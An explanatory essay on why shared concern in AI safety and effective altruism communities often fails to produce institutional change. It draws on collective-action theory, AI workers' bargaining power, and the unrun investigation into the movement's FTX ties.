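# How shared concern becomes institutional change in AI safety communities

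## Who decides in AI safety communities, and what counts as change

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The phrase "AI safety communities" covers the people who work on it or worry enough to argue about it, including staff at AI companies, academics, employees of nonprofits and charitable funders, and participants in a few internet forums.

Members of these communities often agree that an institution should change, for example that a company should drop a contract or a funder should pay for an inquiry. Such agreement frequently changes nothing because it is only *diffuse pressure*, meaning support spread over many people, none of whom makes the change a top priority. Many people in the effective altruism movement, for instance, favoured an investigation of its ties to the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but nobody ran one. A commenter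 on the forum post *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* had the impression that people would support an inquiry if someone made the "heroic effort" to do it well, but did not expect that to happen and thought people were setting the standard too high.

These people want *institutional change*, a lasting change in what an organisation does or is bound to do, such as a policy, contract term, investigation or law. To get it, they need a *decision-maker*, the person or body able to grant it. Who that is depends on which part of the community the demand concerns.

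### Companies, and the governments above them

The frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In each, employees answer to managers, managers to a chief executive and the chief executive to a board, so somebody has the formal power to change any policy or contract. Finding that person can take some care. For example, a researcher in Google DeepMind's London office who objects to one of Google's customers needs a decision from Google, its parent company.

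Some changes cannot be made by one firm alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported experts' explanation for why a company's head would ask a government for this. They said that a firm that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and that the companies would want a neutral body to verify that everyone else had slowed as well.

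### Movements, funders and forums

Besides the AI companies, AI safety communities include two overlapping movements. Effective altruism, or EA, developed around 2010 among philosophers and donors who wanted to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many members came to see AI as one of the gravest risks. The rationalist community, whose members are interested in reasoning well, gathers on the forum LessWrong. Nonprofits close to both movements do research, train newcomers and advise governments. Their directors and boards can decide what they do, and the people who run a forum can decide what appears on it.

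Nobody is in charge of a movement as a whole. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, describes how that movement works in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023). Anyone may call themselves part of it, nobody owns the name, and there is no chief executive. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum, disclaims any control over the community. There is no membership roll, so members cannot vote to adopt a policy or remove a leader. MacAskill calls this a "do-ocracy", in which things happen when someone takes them on, and the usual reason something has not happened is that no one tried.

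Concentrated funding makes the structure less flat than it may seem. In 2023, MacAskill estimated that a single funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), supplied around 70% of the money for building the movement, and that any project needing $1 million a year or more probably depended on it. MacAskill also listed 17 senior figures, including himself, all of whom had worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior posts at Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed most of the movement's projects. A few people can therefore have a lot of influence even when no one is in charge. A funder of that size can stop most large projects by declining to fund them, though it can't order volunteers and forum members to start one.

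A firm, by contrast, can give orders. MacAskill distinguished authority, where refusing an instruction brings a penalty such as docked pay, from deference to someone's judgement and from persuasion by reasons, and thought authority was rare in effective altruism. A demand addressed to the whole movement therefore has no definite recipient. Lizka Vaintrob (2022), in *EA should taboo "EA should"*, argued that effective altruism is not an agent, so anyone who writes that "EA should" do something, as people often do on the EA Forum, needs to think through who would do it. MacAskill also thought the confusion did practical harm, because people who assume that the central organisations are handling every problem see no need to fill the gaps themselves.

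Such proposals lack an *owner*, the person or organisation that has accepted responsibility for getting a particular change made. MacAskill illustrates this with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A lifeguard is formally responsible for the child, and so is a passer-by who has waded in and announced that they have it covered. Everyone else on the bank could help but hasn't accepted responsibility. A helper whose attempt keeps other people from helping is an awkward case in between. A committee that only partly takes up an issue can have the same effect, because onlookers mistake it for the owner and don't step in.

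### Six steps from concern to change

When many people each want a change moderately, it has to pass through six steps.

1. **Private concern.** Someone concludes that something is wrong.
2. **Expression.** They tell other people, at some cost in time or standing. Here *free riding* tempts them, that is, leaving the cost of a shared benefit to others while still enjoying it. They may also face a *volunteer's dilemma*, in which one person's costly act would benefit everyone and each hopes another will do it. Fear plays a part as well. When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the statement's list of signatories on its first day, 267 of the 1,134 had withheld their names.
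3. **Aggregation.** Scattered opinions become a visible common position. People differ in their *participation threshold*, the number of others who must act before they will join, and they cannot tell whether it has been met without some *common knowledge*, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Google and OpenAI staff who signed a 2026 letter on military AI wrote that the government's attempt to divide their companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Two devices can help at this step: an *assurance contract*, a pledge that binds only if enough other people make it too, and an *information escrow*, a service that holds a confidential report and releases it only on set conditions, such as a matching report.
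4. **Reaching a decision-maker.** The demand arrives with someone who can grant it.
5. **Ownership.** Somebody does the work of drafting, negotiating and answering objections. The owner may be a *persistent advocate*, someone who makes one change a priority and keeps working on it after others stop.
6. **Holding.** The change survives once attention has moved elsewhere.

A failure at any step stops the change. If each of the six steps had a 70% chance of success, independent of the others, all six would succeed only about 12% of the time. In practice, the steps are not always so separate. A respected researcher whom the chief executive listens to may not need wider support, and an owner who appears early can organise expression and aggregation that would otherwise not occur.

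Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider set of disputes. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* examined 43 cases in which affected people, employees or campaigners made demands of those who build or use AI systems. Strength in one respect could not make up for weakness in another. A strong coalition, for instance, could not replace a legal means of enforcement. The study also treats enforcing a promised change as a separate stage. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's disability benefits. Those affected won a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace the algorithm, but the state had still not finished doing so by 2026. Pi and colleagues chose their cases for variety and from disputes that had become public, so they give no success rate, and their sample would not include quiet efforts inside a company.

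### How strong an outcome is

Pi and colleagues classify outcomes mainly by reach, from compensation for one person to the reform of a whole policy. How hard an outcome would be to reverse is also a useful measure for the requests that AI safety communities make.

| Outcome | What the decision-maker does | What it takes to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Admits that the concern exists | Nothing, since there is no promise to break |
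| Public statement | Takes a position in public | Some embarrassment |
| Voluntary policy | Adopts a rule for itself | A new decision by the same people |
| Binding term | Accepts an obligation to another party, as in a contract | The other party's consent, or a breach |
| Law | Comes under a rule that a state enforces | A legislature or a court |

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" as companies, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Their public endorsement did not commit either company to slow down. A voluntary policy requires more of a company, but the company can still change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on the safeguards that more capable models require, once included a provision for a hard pause in development. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, attributes Anthropic's removal of that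 provision to the company's wish to maintain momentum.

Binding agreements and laws can fail too if nobody enforces them. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to clauses that ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology and promised an independent ethics board to govern any artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability). According to Lovely (2026), in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the board met only once, in 2015. Pi and colleagues report that several European authorities have fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

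### Exit, voice and the bargaining power of AI staff

A decision-maker who hears a demand can still refuse it. Refusal is harder when the people making the demand have *leverage*, meaning they can harm the decision-maker's interests or withhold something the decision-maker needs. In the standard framework, which the economist Albert Hirschman proposed in 1970, people who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave, but every departure also removes a critic, and those who care most are often the first to go.

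Leaving a movement that has no formal membership is easy but usually achieves little. Someone who stops reading the EA Forum withholds nothing that a funder needs. A leading AI researcher has more leverage, and *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives the fullest early account of why. It reviews campaigns from 2013 to 2019, including the 2018 petition by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that Google then declined to renew. It also assesses five conditions that workers' bargaining power depends on.

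Four of the five conditions favoured AI staff. Their employers' products needed constant upkeep, and the large technology companies mostly sold to the public, so they had to consider public opinion. The work required skilled people whom the companies could not easily replace. Demand for such people exceeded supply, so much that specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. They also seemed willing to quit. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. The fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers, because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed nondisclosure agreements.

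The same scarcity can also give people outside a firm influence. In 2018 fifty people signed a pledge to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean research university, because they believed one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.

Belfield left open whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand, and whether a larger AI workforce would remain as cohesive. Later writers have been less hopeful. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) still thinks AI workers can change what their companies do, but observes that their resistance seems to have lessened in recent years. For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 people organising technology workers in the United States. They describe a workforce facing mass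 layoffs and retaliation, in which many foreign employees hold visas that tie them to their employer. However, their interviewees ranged from engineers to gig workers, and an AI researcher with several rival job offers has much less to fear from dismissal.

Automation threatens even that researcher's position. Companies are trying to build AI that can do AI research, and Lovely argues that once they succeed, they can replace their most expensive staff with computer chips. The process is under way. Nolan reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's models were writing the large majority of the code added to its own codebase. *AI safety has 12 months left* applies the argument to safety researchers, whose threat to leave works only if their departure creates a problem the company cannot solve another way. One commenter on the post doubted that safety researchers had ever had leverage, and suggested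 that companies might fund safety work only to keep their star capabilities researchers (those who make the models more powerful) content. Another called the claim that safety researchers have no leverage "really, really false". Belfield's framework suggests that if those star researchers care about safety themselves, a safety team can draw on bargaining power it would not have alone.

The size of the demand also matters. Lovely thinks AI workers can influence whether their employer signs a particular military contract, but does not expect them to turn a company away from its central aim of building ever more capable AI. In the cases Pi and colleagues studied, visible coalitions also fell short when they challenged an institution's core interests over harms that had not yet occurred.

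Some staff are now trying to formalise their leverage. Silicon Valley's white-collar workers have mostly avoided unions, according to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026), but in May 2026 Google DeepMind's British employees voted to unionise, the first at a frontier AI company to do so. Talks about voluntary recognition went badly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that settles disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support for a legally binding ballot. Google DeepMind responded that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. The ballot would cover between 1,000 and 1,200 people. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the organisers want a right to refuse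 certain projects on ethical grounds. If that right were written into employment contracts, it would be binding and could outlast the talent shortage that gives these employees their leverage today.

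## Why many people's moderate concern can leave nobody acting

Employees' leverage has no effect unless someone uses it, but using it takes time and carries some risk, so each employee has a reason to leave it to a colleague. Economists and sociologists have studied that reluctance since the 1960s. Political scientists have also pointed out that even when people do speak up, leaders can deal with only a few demands at a time.

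### Free riding

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson concluded that people in a large group usually won't find it worthwhile to contribute to a common goal, even if achieving it would benefit them all. Each person can enjoy the result without having helped, and one person's help makes little difference to whether it happens.

Suppose 200 employees want their company to publish the results of its safety tests. Each would give up five hours to get this, and getting it would take one person 100 hours of drafting, meetings and reminders. Together they value the change at 1,000 hours, ten times the time it would take. But whoever took on the job would spend 100 hours on something worth five hours to them, so nobody does it.

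Splitting the work equally would take each of the 200 employees only half an hour. But if progress is proportional to the work done, each half-hour achieves one two-hundredth of the change, which is worth about a minute and a half of their own time to the person who does the work. Each employee therefore does best by keeping the half-hour and hoping that the other 199 go ahead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a smaller group could also do the work for everyone. Here 21 people would be enough. At just under 4.8 hours each, they would gain slightly more than they put in, even if the other 179 did nothing. However, each of the 21 would rather be one of the 179, and if they stopped work to punish the free riders, they would lose the change too. An assurance contract is one way to keep such a group working together.

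The outcome is different if the same total is less evenly spread. Suppose one employee would give 120 hours to see the results published and the other 199 would give about 4.4 hours each, which still adds up to about 1,000. That one employee gains by doing the whole job alone, and everyone else benefits. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". He also noted that the arrangement is unfair, because the keenest member does all the work and gets only a small part of the benefit (12% here). A staff survey that added up support for the change would give the two companies the same score, although only one of them would publish its results.

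Lecture notes on Olson from MIT OpenCourseWare list other ways to overcome the free-rider problem. Members of a small group can see that their own contribution matters, and a group of any size can offer rewards that only contributors receive. The most obvious such reward is a salary. If a funder pays someone to work on the change for three weeks, that removes the free-rider problem for that person, though somebody still has to persuade the funder.

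Altruism weakens Olson's argument, which seems to fit trade associations better than it fits people who say they want to do good. An employee who counted colleagues' gains as their own would compare 100 hours with 1,000 and start work. But altruists also have other good uses for 100 hours, so they may reasonably think that the job needs doing and that someone else should do it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

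Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled that idea as a game. Each of N people receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses an amount c, which is smaller than b. Unlike Olson's employees, each person would act if they knew that nobody else would. They would still leave the job to others if they knew that somebody else would do it.

People who can talk to each other can choose one person to act. When they can't talk, and nothing distinguishes one person from another, game theorists look for a solution in which everyone acts with the same probability. For that solution to be stable, each person must expect to do equally well by acting or abstaining, or everyone would switch to the better option. We write q for the probability that any one person abstains.

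- Acting gives b − c for certain.
- Abstaining gives b unless all the other N − 1 people abstain too, which has probability q^(N−1). On average it gives b × (1 − q^(N−1)).

Setting the two equal gives q^(N−1) = c/b, so each person abstains with probability **q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))**. The chance that all N abstain, and nothing happens, is q^N, or **(c/b)^(N/(N−1))**. The results below assume that the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit to each person (c/b = 1/5).

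| Number of people | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Adding people makes each of them much less likely to act, and the group somewhat more likely to fail. But however large the group, the chance of failure never exceeds c/b, the ratio of cost to benefit, which here is 20%. If the cost is 90% of the benefit, even in a group of two, both people will hold back 81% of the time. So when a job that many people want done goes undone, the cost of doing it is a more likely explanation than the number of people who could have done it.

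Diekmann also observed that the players do poorly under this solution. Each receives b − c on average, the same as by volunteering every time, so they gain nothing by hoping someone else will step in.

Laboratory experiments support only part of the theory. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the formula predicts, but that rounds in which nobody volunteered became rarer as groups grew. Some randomness in people's choices can explain this, because in a big enough group somebody is likely to act even when it isn't quite in their interest.

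In real groups, acting is also harder for some people than for others. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) had 252 students in Zurich play a game in which one player could steal 50 units from each of the others. Any victim could pay 25 units to recover everybody's money. Each victim paid 47% of the time when there were two victims and 24% when there were five, but the larger groups recovered the money about as often as the smaller ones.

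In another version, the experimenters raised the cost to 35 for every victim except one. Players mostly left the job to that person, although they couldn't discuss it and changed groups every round. The victim with the lower cost paid 88% of the time in groups of two and 73% in groups of five. By the last five of 15 rounds, the gap had narrowed, with rates of 90% and 84%. Przepiorka and Diekmann had not planned this analysis over time and wanted further experiments to confirm it. Still, the main result suggests that a modest, visible difference in cost can settle who acts. On an internet forum, there is often no such difference, because hundreds of readers could write a proposal about equally well and none of them is the obvious person to do it.

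### Bystanders in the laboratory and on the street

The best-known evidence that people leave action to others predates Diekmann's formula. In 1964, newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping. That account, which later research has questioned, led the psychologists Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, to test whether the presence of other witnesses could itself discourage people from helping.

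Each student sat alone in a room and discussed college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One voice mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to be having one, choking and begging for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not know what any other listener was doing. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported the emergency before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others.

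The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students, but the differences were unlikely to be due to chance. The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned too. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn over whether to help.

The results are less bleak for the victim. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With the experiment's figures, this is about 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. The main disadvantage of a larger group was delay. By 45 seconds, about half of lone listeners had responded, while nobody in the largest group had.

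For *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and on average nearly four did. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%.

These findings are compatible with Darley and Latané's because they describe how often anyone in the crowd stepped in, not how likely a given person was to do so. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders. If each had acted independently with a probability of 14%, somebody would have stepped in about 91% of the time. In *Social relations and presence of others affect bystander intervention*, Liebst, Philpot and colleagues observed both patterns in footage of 81 assaults in Copenhagen. Individuals were less likely to intervene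 when more people were present, yet someone did so in 85% of cases. The lower individual rate may not reflect reluctance, since a few people can break up a fight and the rest may see that they aren't needed.

A personal tie mattered far more than the size of the crowd. Bystanders who knew someone in the conflict had roughly 20 times the odds of intervening that strangers did. The researchers warned that this estimate may be too high, because the people coding the videos may have inferred a friendship from seeing somebody step in. Even a much smaller effect would fit the point about uneven concern, since a friend of the victim has more at stake than a passer-by.

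It is also easier to intervene in a street fight than in an institutional problem. Everyone present can see the fight and whether anyone has stepped in. Employees worried about a contract can't see whether a colleague has already raised it privately with the chief executive, so their position is more like that of the students on the intercom. Philpot and colleagues also counted a calming gesture as intervention, and that takes a few seconds. The closest equivalent in AI safety communities is a critical comment on a forum. Many people post those, but the 100-hour job may still have nobody responsible for it.

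An experiment with online workers offers a closer comparison. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people to check user comments for hate speech, in teams of 3, 30 or 300. After the paid task, they asked each worker to check another 30 comments. If at least one person in a team volunteered, everyone in it would get a €0.90 bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, regardless of team size, so a team of 300 would have had more than 150 volunteers when it needed only one. Workers who expected a teammate to volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, whereas the theory predicts they would be less likely to.

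The purpose of the work seems to have mattered. When the researchers made clear to a further set of workers that volunteering would achieve nothing beyond the bonus, team size did affect how many volunteered. People who believe in a cause may therefore be less inclined to leave the work to others in a large group than Diekmann's formula implies. But the task took about 15 minutes and had a clear end, and the employer asked each worker individually. Someone considering a months-long inquiry into their own community usually hasn't been individually asked to run it, and would have to give up much more to do so.

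### Limited attention among decision-makers

Suppose now that all 200 employees overcome their reluctance. The company asks them to rank 15 issues they want its leaders to address, and they all rank publishing the safety tests sixth. If their opinions on the other 14 issues are evenly spread, each of those issues has an average rank of about 8.1, so publishing the tests has the best average rank of all 15.

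The leaders have time for three issues, so they count how often each one appears in somebody's top three. The other 14 issues appear about 43 times each, while publishing the tests doesn't appear at all. The request comes last even though nobody has been free riding, everyone has answered honestly and the leaders want to please their staff. Waiting doesn't help either if three new and more pressing issues turn up for every three that the leaders finish.

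Leaders could rescue the proposal in this example by using average ranks, but they seldom hold such a ballot. They hear from the people who bring something up, and people tend to bring up what they care about most.

The political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues come up for decision in government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He distinguished the subjects that officials were paying attention to from the much shorter list on which they were about to decide. An issue usually reached the shorter list when officials saw a problem at the same time as somebody had a worked-out proposal ready and the political mood was favourable. Kingdon called such an opening a policy window. It might follow a disaster or a change of government, and it tended to close quickly. Concern that rises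 during a scandal can therefore lead to nothing if nobody has a proposal ready. Kingdon gave much of the credit for successful changes to "policy entrepreneurs", who, much like persistent advocates, had invested time and reputation in a proposal and were waiting for an opening.

Kingdon's account drew on 1972 work by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who described universities as "organized anarchies", with unclear goals and participants who drift in and out. Such an organisation's decisions depend heavily on which problems, solutions and people happen to be present at the same time. The description would also fit a movement without a chief executive or a membership list.

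In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner found that most yearly changes in American federal spending programmes were tiny and a few were enormous, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would produce. They argue that because attention is scarce, governments neglect most warning signs until a problem becomes impossible to ignore, and then overreact. If companies and charities behave in the same way, a gradual rise in concern among staff won't bring a gradual response, and a long silence from leaders would be weak evidence that they oppose the change.

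Delegation eases the limit on attention. A government handles thousands of matters at once by giving them to departments, and only those that need a decision from the top have to wait for one. A large AI company can do the same, and an issue that ranks sixth for the chief executive may rank first for a head of policy with the authority to settle it. A nonprofit with a dozen staff has fewer people to delegate to. Jones and Baumgartner's evidence comes from government, so it is uncertain how tightly attention limits companies or nonprofits.

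Asking whether anyone has made a specific request to the decision-maker can often distinguish this obstacle from the others. If nobody has, free riding or a volunteer's dilemma is the more likely explanation. If a finished proposal has gone unanswered for months, more signatures from moderate supporters may help less than one person who asks about it every week.

### How a few people can supply a shared good

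Many large groups have done what Olson thought unlikely. *Let George Do It*, a paper that builds on Diekmann's game, remarks that it is "not hard to find examples". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented some of the most durable in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Swiss herders and Spanish irrigators, for example, had managed shared pasture and water for centuries without selling them off or handing them to the state. They made their own rules, watched one another and punished offenders, lightly at first and more heavily if they persisted.

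Ostrom later argued, in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), that most populations contain two kinds of people besides the egoists Olson assumed: conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as enough others do, and people willing to pay to punish free riders. In laboratory games where contributing nothing is the most profitable choice, players typically begin by giving 40% to 60% of their money. Contributions then fall as cooperators discover that others are giving less, but they rise if the players can talk face to face. Herders who share a pasture can talk face to face, know each other, and can see who is cheating. A research team at an AI company meets these conditions better than a forum whose users may be anonymous and can leave at any time.

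The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver argued in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993) that Olson's followers paid too much attention to the average member of a group. Shared goods usually come from a small number of people who are unusually interested or have unusual resources, so a group needs enough of these people, not contributions from everyone.

On this view, a larger group can have an advantage. Publishing a company's safety tests takes the same 100 hours whether 200 people want it or 2,000. Suppose one person in 500 cares enough to do the whole job alone. A group of 200 then has about a 33% chance of containing such a person, and a group of 2,000 has a 98% chance. If a group contains several such people, Diekmann's problem can return, since each may wait for the others. But they are few enough to find one another and agree on who will start.

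Marwell and Oliver also showed that participation depends on how much the early contributions achieve. In some campaigns the first contributions achieve the most, so a few enthusiasts can get most of the way and the rest have little reason to join. In others the early work achieves almost nothing. The first dozen hours spent on a proposal, for example, may produce only a draft that no decision-maker has read. A critical mass has to do this early work before further contributions achieve enough for less interested people to find it worthwhile to help.

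Strong motivation is of limited use without the means to act on it. A junior researcher may care more than anyone else about a contract but have no way to reach the executive who signed it, while a senior colleague with easy access ranks it sixth among their concerns. The few people with both motivation and access may also want something different from what their colleagues want, and because they write the proposal and attend the meetings, their version is the one the decision-maker sees.

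## The FTX investigation that many wanted and nobody ran

After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, many people in effective altruism wanted an account of how their movement had dealt with FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comprehensive one. People argued about why mostly in public, on the EA Forum, so their explanations can be compared with what happened afterwards.

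A year after FTX collapsed, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers, lenders and investors, and he received a 25-year prison sentence, according to The Block's *FTX Group paid 25 million to settle whistleblowers claims*. He had been close to effective altruism long before he was rich. He sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), briefly worked there, and gave at least about a tenth of all the money that the careers charity 80,000 Hours raised in its first six years. In *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, the pseudonymous forum user AnonymousEAForumAccount (2024) gathered these ties from scattered sources and complained that no leader had set them out in one place.

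That author thought it very unlikely that the movement's leaders had known about the fraud. The open questions were about earlier warnings. *Time* had reported that former colleagues told several leaders in 2018 that Bankman-Fried was dishonest. According to the *New Yorker*, someone warned a private Slack group of leaders in July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed, that Bankman-Fried was under criminal investigation. MacAskill said he did not recall seeing that message. As of July 2024, no leader had said publicly who had read it or what they had done about it.

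### From the collapse to 2026

Calls for an inquiry began early. *CEA EV OP RP should engage an independent investigator*, a forum post written when the fraud was still only "likely", asked four organisations to hire an investigator before anybody implicated could hide evidence. Its author hesitated to publish it because the organisations' leaders or lawyers might already be considering the idea.

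One of the four, Effective Ventures, did hire the law firm Mintz shortly after the collapse. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, said his team reviewed tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of witnesses. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The investigation's main purpose was to reduce the charity's legal exposure. The charity announced the conclusion in December 2023 but did not publish detailed findings. This and related legal work cost more than $750,000.

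The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, ran its own inquiry and was satisfied that the trustees had moved quickly to protect the charity's assets and resolve conflicts of interest. In its response, Effective Ventures (2024) quoted the regulator's finding that no trustee had acted against the charity's interests. But the Commission was examining one charity's money and governance, and most of what Mintz learned stayed private, so the wider movement did not find out from either inquiry what its leaders had done with the warnings.

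A third effort looked at the movement as a whole, with far fewer resources. Julia Wise of CEA, Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy spent about two person-months in 2023 on a project considering possible reforms. *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (2023) reports that Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries and catalogued nearly everything written about reform on the forum in the previous year. The three produced advice on boards, whistleblowing and conflicts of interest. They also listed four projects they wanted to see but lacked the capacity to carry out, including a comprehensive investigation of the movement's connections with FTX.

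In April 2024, Rob Bensinger, a longtime forum participant, asked publicly why no such investigation existed. Rebecca Kagan then disclosed, in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, that she had resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' American arm in 2023 over how it and the movement's leaders had handled FTX. She had kept quiet until then because speaking out had personal downsides and she did not expect it to make a difference. Zach Robinson, CEA's chief executive, had cited changes to the board as evidence of reform, but Kagan had left partly because she thought reform was lacking.

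AnonymousEAForumAccount's long call for an investigation followed in July 2024. In October, Robinson, who also ran Effective Ventures' American arm, explained at length why he did not plan to commission one. By then Effective Ventures had settled with FTX's bankruptcy estate, replaced both its boards and tightened its checks on donors. It had also begun to split itself into independent organisations, which *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* presented as a way to make the movement more resilient. Discussion of an investigation then faded. In August 2026, a mirror of the EA Forum listed no posts after July 2025 that linked to AnonymousEAForumAccount's call.

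### Legal risk and cost

Bensinger put his question to an anonymous person who had been involved in the movement's response to the collapse. This person blamed mostly practical difficulties. Lawyers were telling people not to talk about FTX, confidentiality agreements covered some relevant meetings, and an investigator could not promise to keep notes secret because a court might demand them. Effective Ventures' board had also stopped some people from speaking publicly while Mintz was at work.

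A CEA employee later gave Bensinger another reason for the delay. The Charity Commission's inquiry was still open, and the regulator might misread a candid remark meant for effective altruists and, at worst, take control of the charity that housed much of the movement. Bensinger no longer found the delay mysterious, though he still thought that people might be underestimating the harm of staying silent.

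An investigation carried real legal risk. The bankruptcy estate of Alameda, FTX's sister company, had sued Nick Beckstead, who had run FTX's charitable foundation while serving as a trustee of Effective Ventures. That case ended only in March 2024. Most other legal obstacles had also shrunk by mid-2024, after Mintz finished, Bankman-Fried's trial ended and the Charity Commission reported. If legal risk had been the main problem, an investigation could have started in the second half of 2024. Legal risk therefore explains the first 18 months much better than the years since, though old confidentiality agreements did not lapse when the trial ended.

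The time and money needed for an investigation did not shrink. One commenter guessed that a proper investigation would take 100 interviews and a year of one person's work, six times the effort of the 2023 reform project. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former board member of Effective Ventures, thought that hiring outside professionals could easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Mintz's bill suggests he was not exaggerating. When volunteering takes this much time or money, the volunteer's dilemma predicts that everyone will probably hold back, even in a small group.

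### Nobody's job

The commenter who guessed the investigation would take a person-year of work also thought no one considered it their job. Whoever took it on would have to speak for the whole movement while criticising powerful people in it.

People suggested several possible hosts for the investigation. Kagan thought CEA was the logical place, but also suggested the leaders of other organisations, the people who attended a private coordination meeting, and staff at Open Philanthropy. AnonymousEAForumAccount proposed new board members at Effective Ventures, CEA's community health team or the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Cotton-Barratt asked whether the author had approached any of them about finding an investigator, but the author had not.

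Conflicts of interest ruled out some of the obvious candidates, since an investigator would need to examine them too. CEA had received a lot of money from FTX. Open Philanthropy could afford an investigation, but Gooen pointed out that it might expose Open Philanthropy's own mistakes. A small independent group would have been more credible, but would have struggled to pay for the work or get the leaders to cooperate.

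Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, said in April 2024 that he had been trying to persuade people to back an investigation for about a year and a half and had found little interest among leaders. He added that Lightcone might offer to do the work if the movement's organisations would cooperate. The idea may have gone nowhere for so long because nobody was responsible for it, but leaders who had heard Habryka's case and remained unpersuaded must have had other reasons.

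### Reputation and power

Habryka, the commenter who thought people were setting the standard for an inquiry too high, suspected that one of those reasons was fear of bad publicity. He believed they set it so high largely because a poor inquiry could damage the movement's reputation. Bensinger's unnamed contact thought protecting reputations had little to do with it.

People set high standards for the investigators. Cotton-Barratt wanted them to have good judgement, no connection to FTX and no obligations to anyone they might criticise. He also wanted them to care more about being fair than about the consequences of what they wrote, and to be able to convince a broad audience that they met these standards. Robinson's requirements were even harder to meet, because he thought sceptics would not trust the movement's own organisations, while an outsider would struggle to understand the movement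 well enough to produce nuanced findings.

None of this shows why the standards were so high, since worry about publicity and worry about treating colleagues unfairly could each lead someone to write the same list. Habryka's practical point holds either way, because people who reject a modest inquiry as inadequate end up with none. A commenter called Jason, who often wrote about the legal side of the affair, said he would rather have a cautious review vetted by lawyers than no review.

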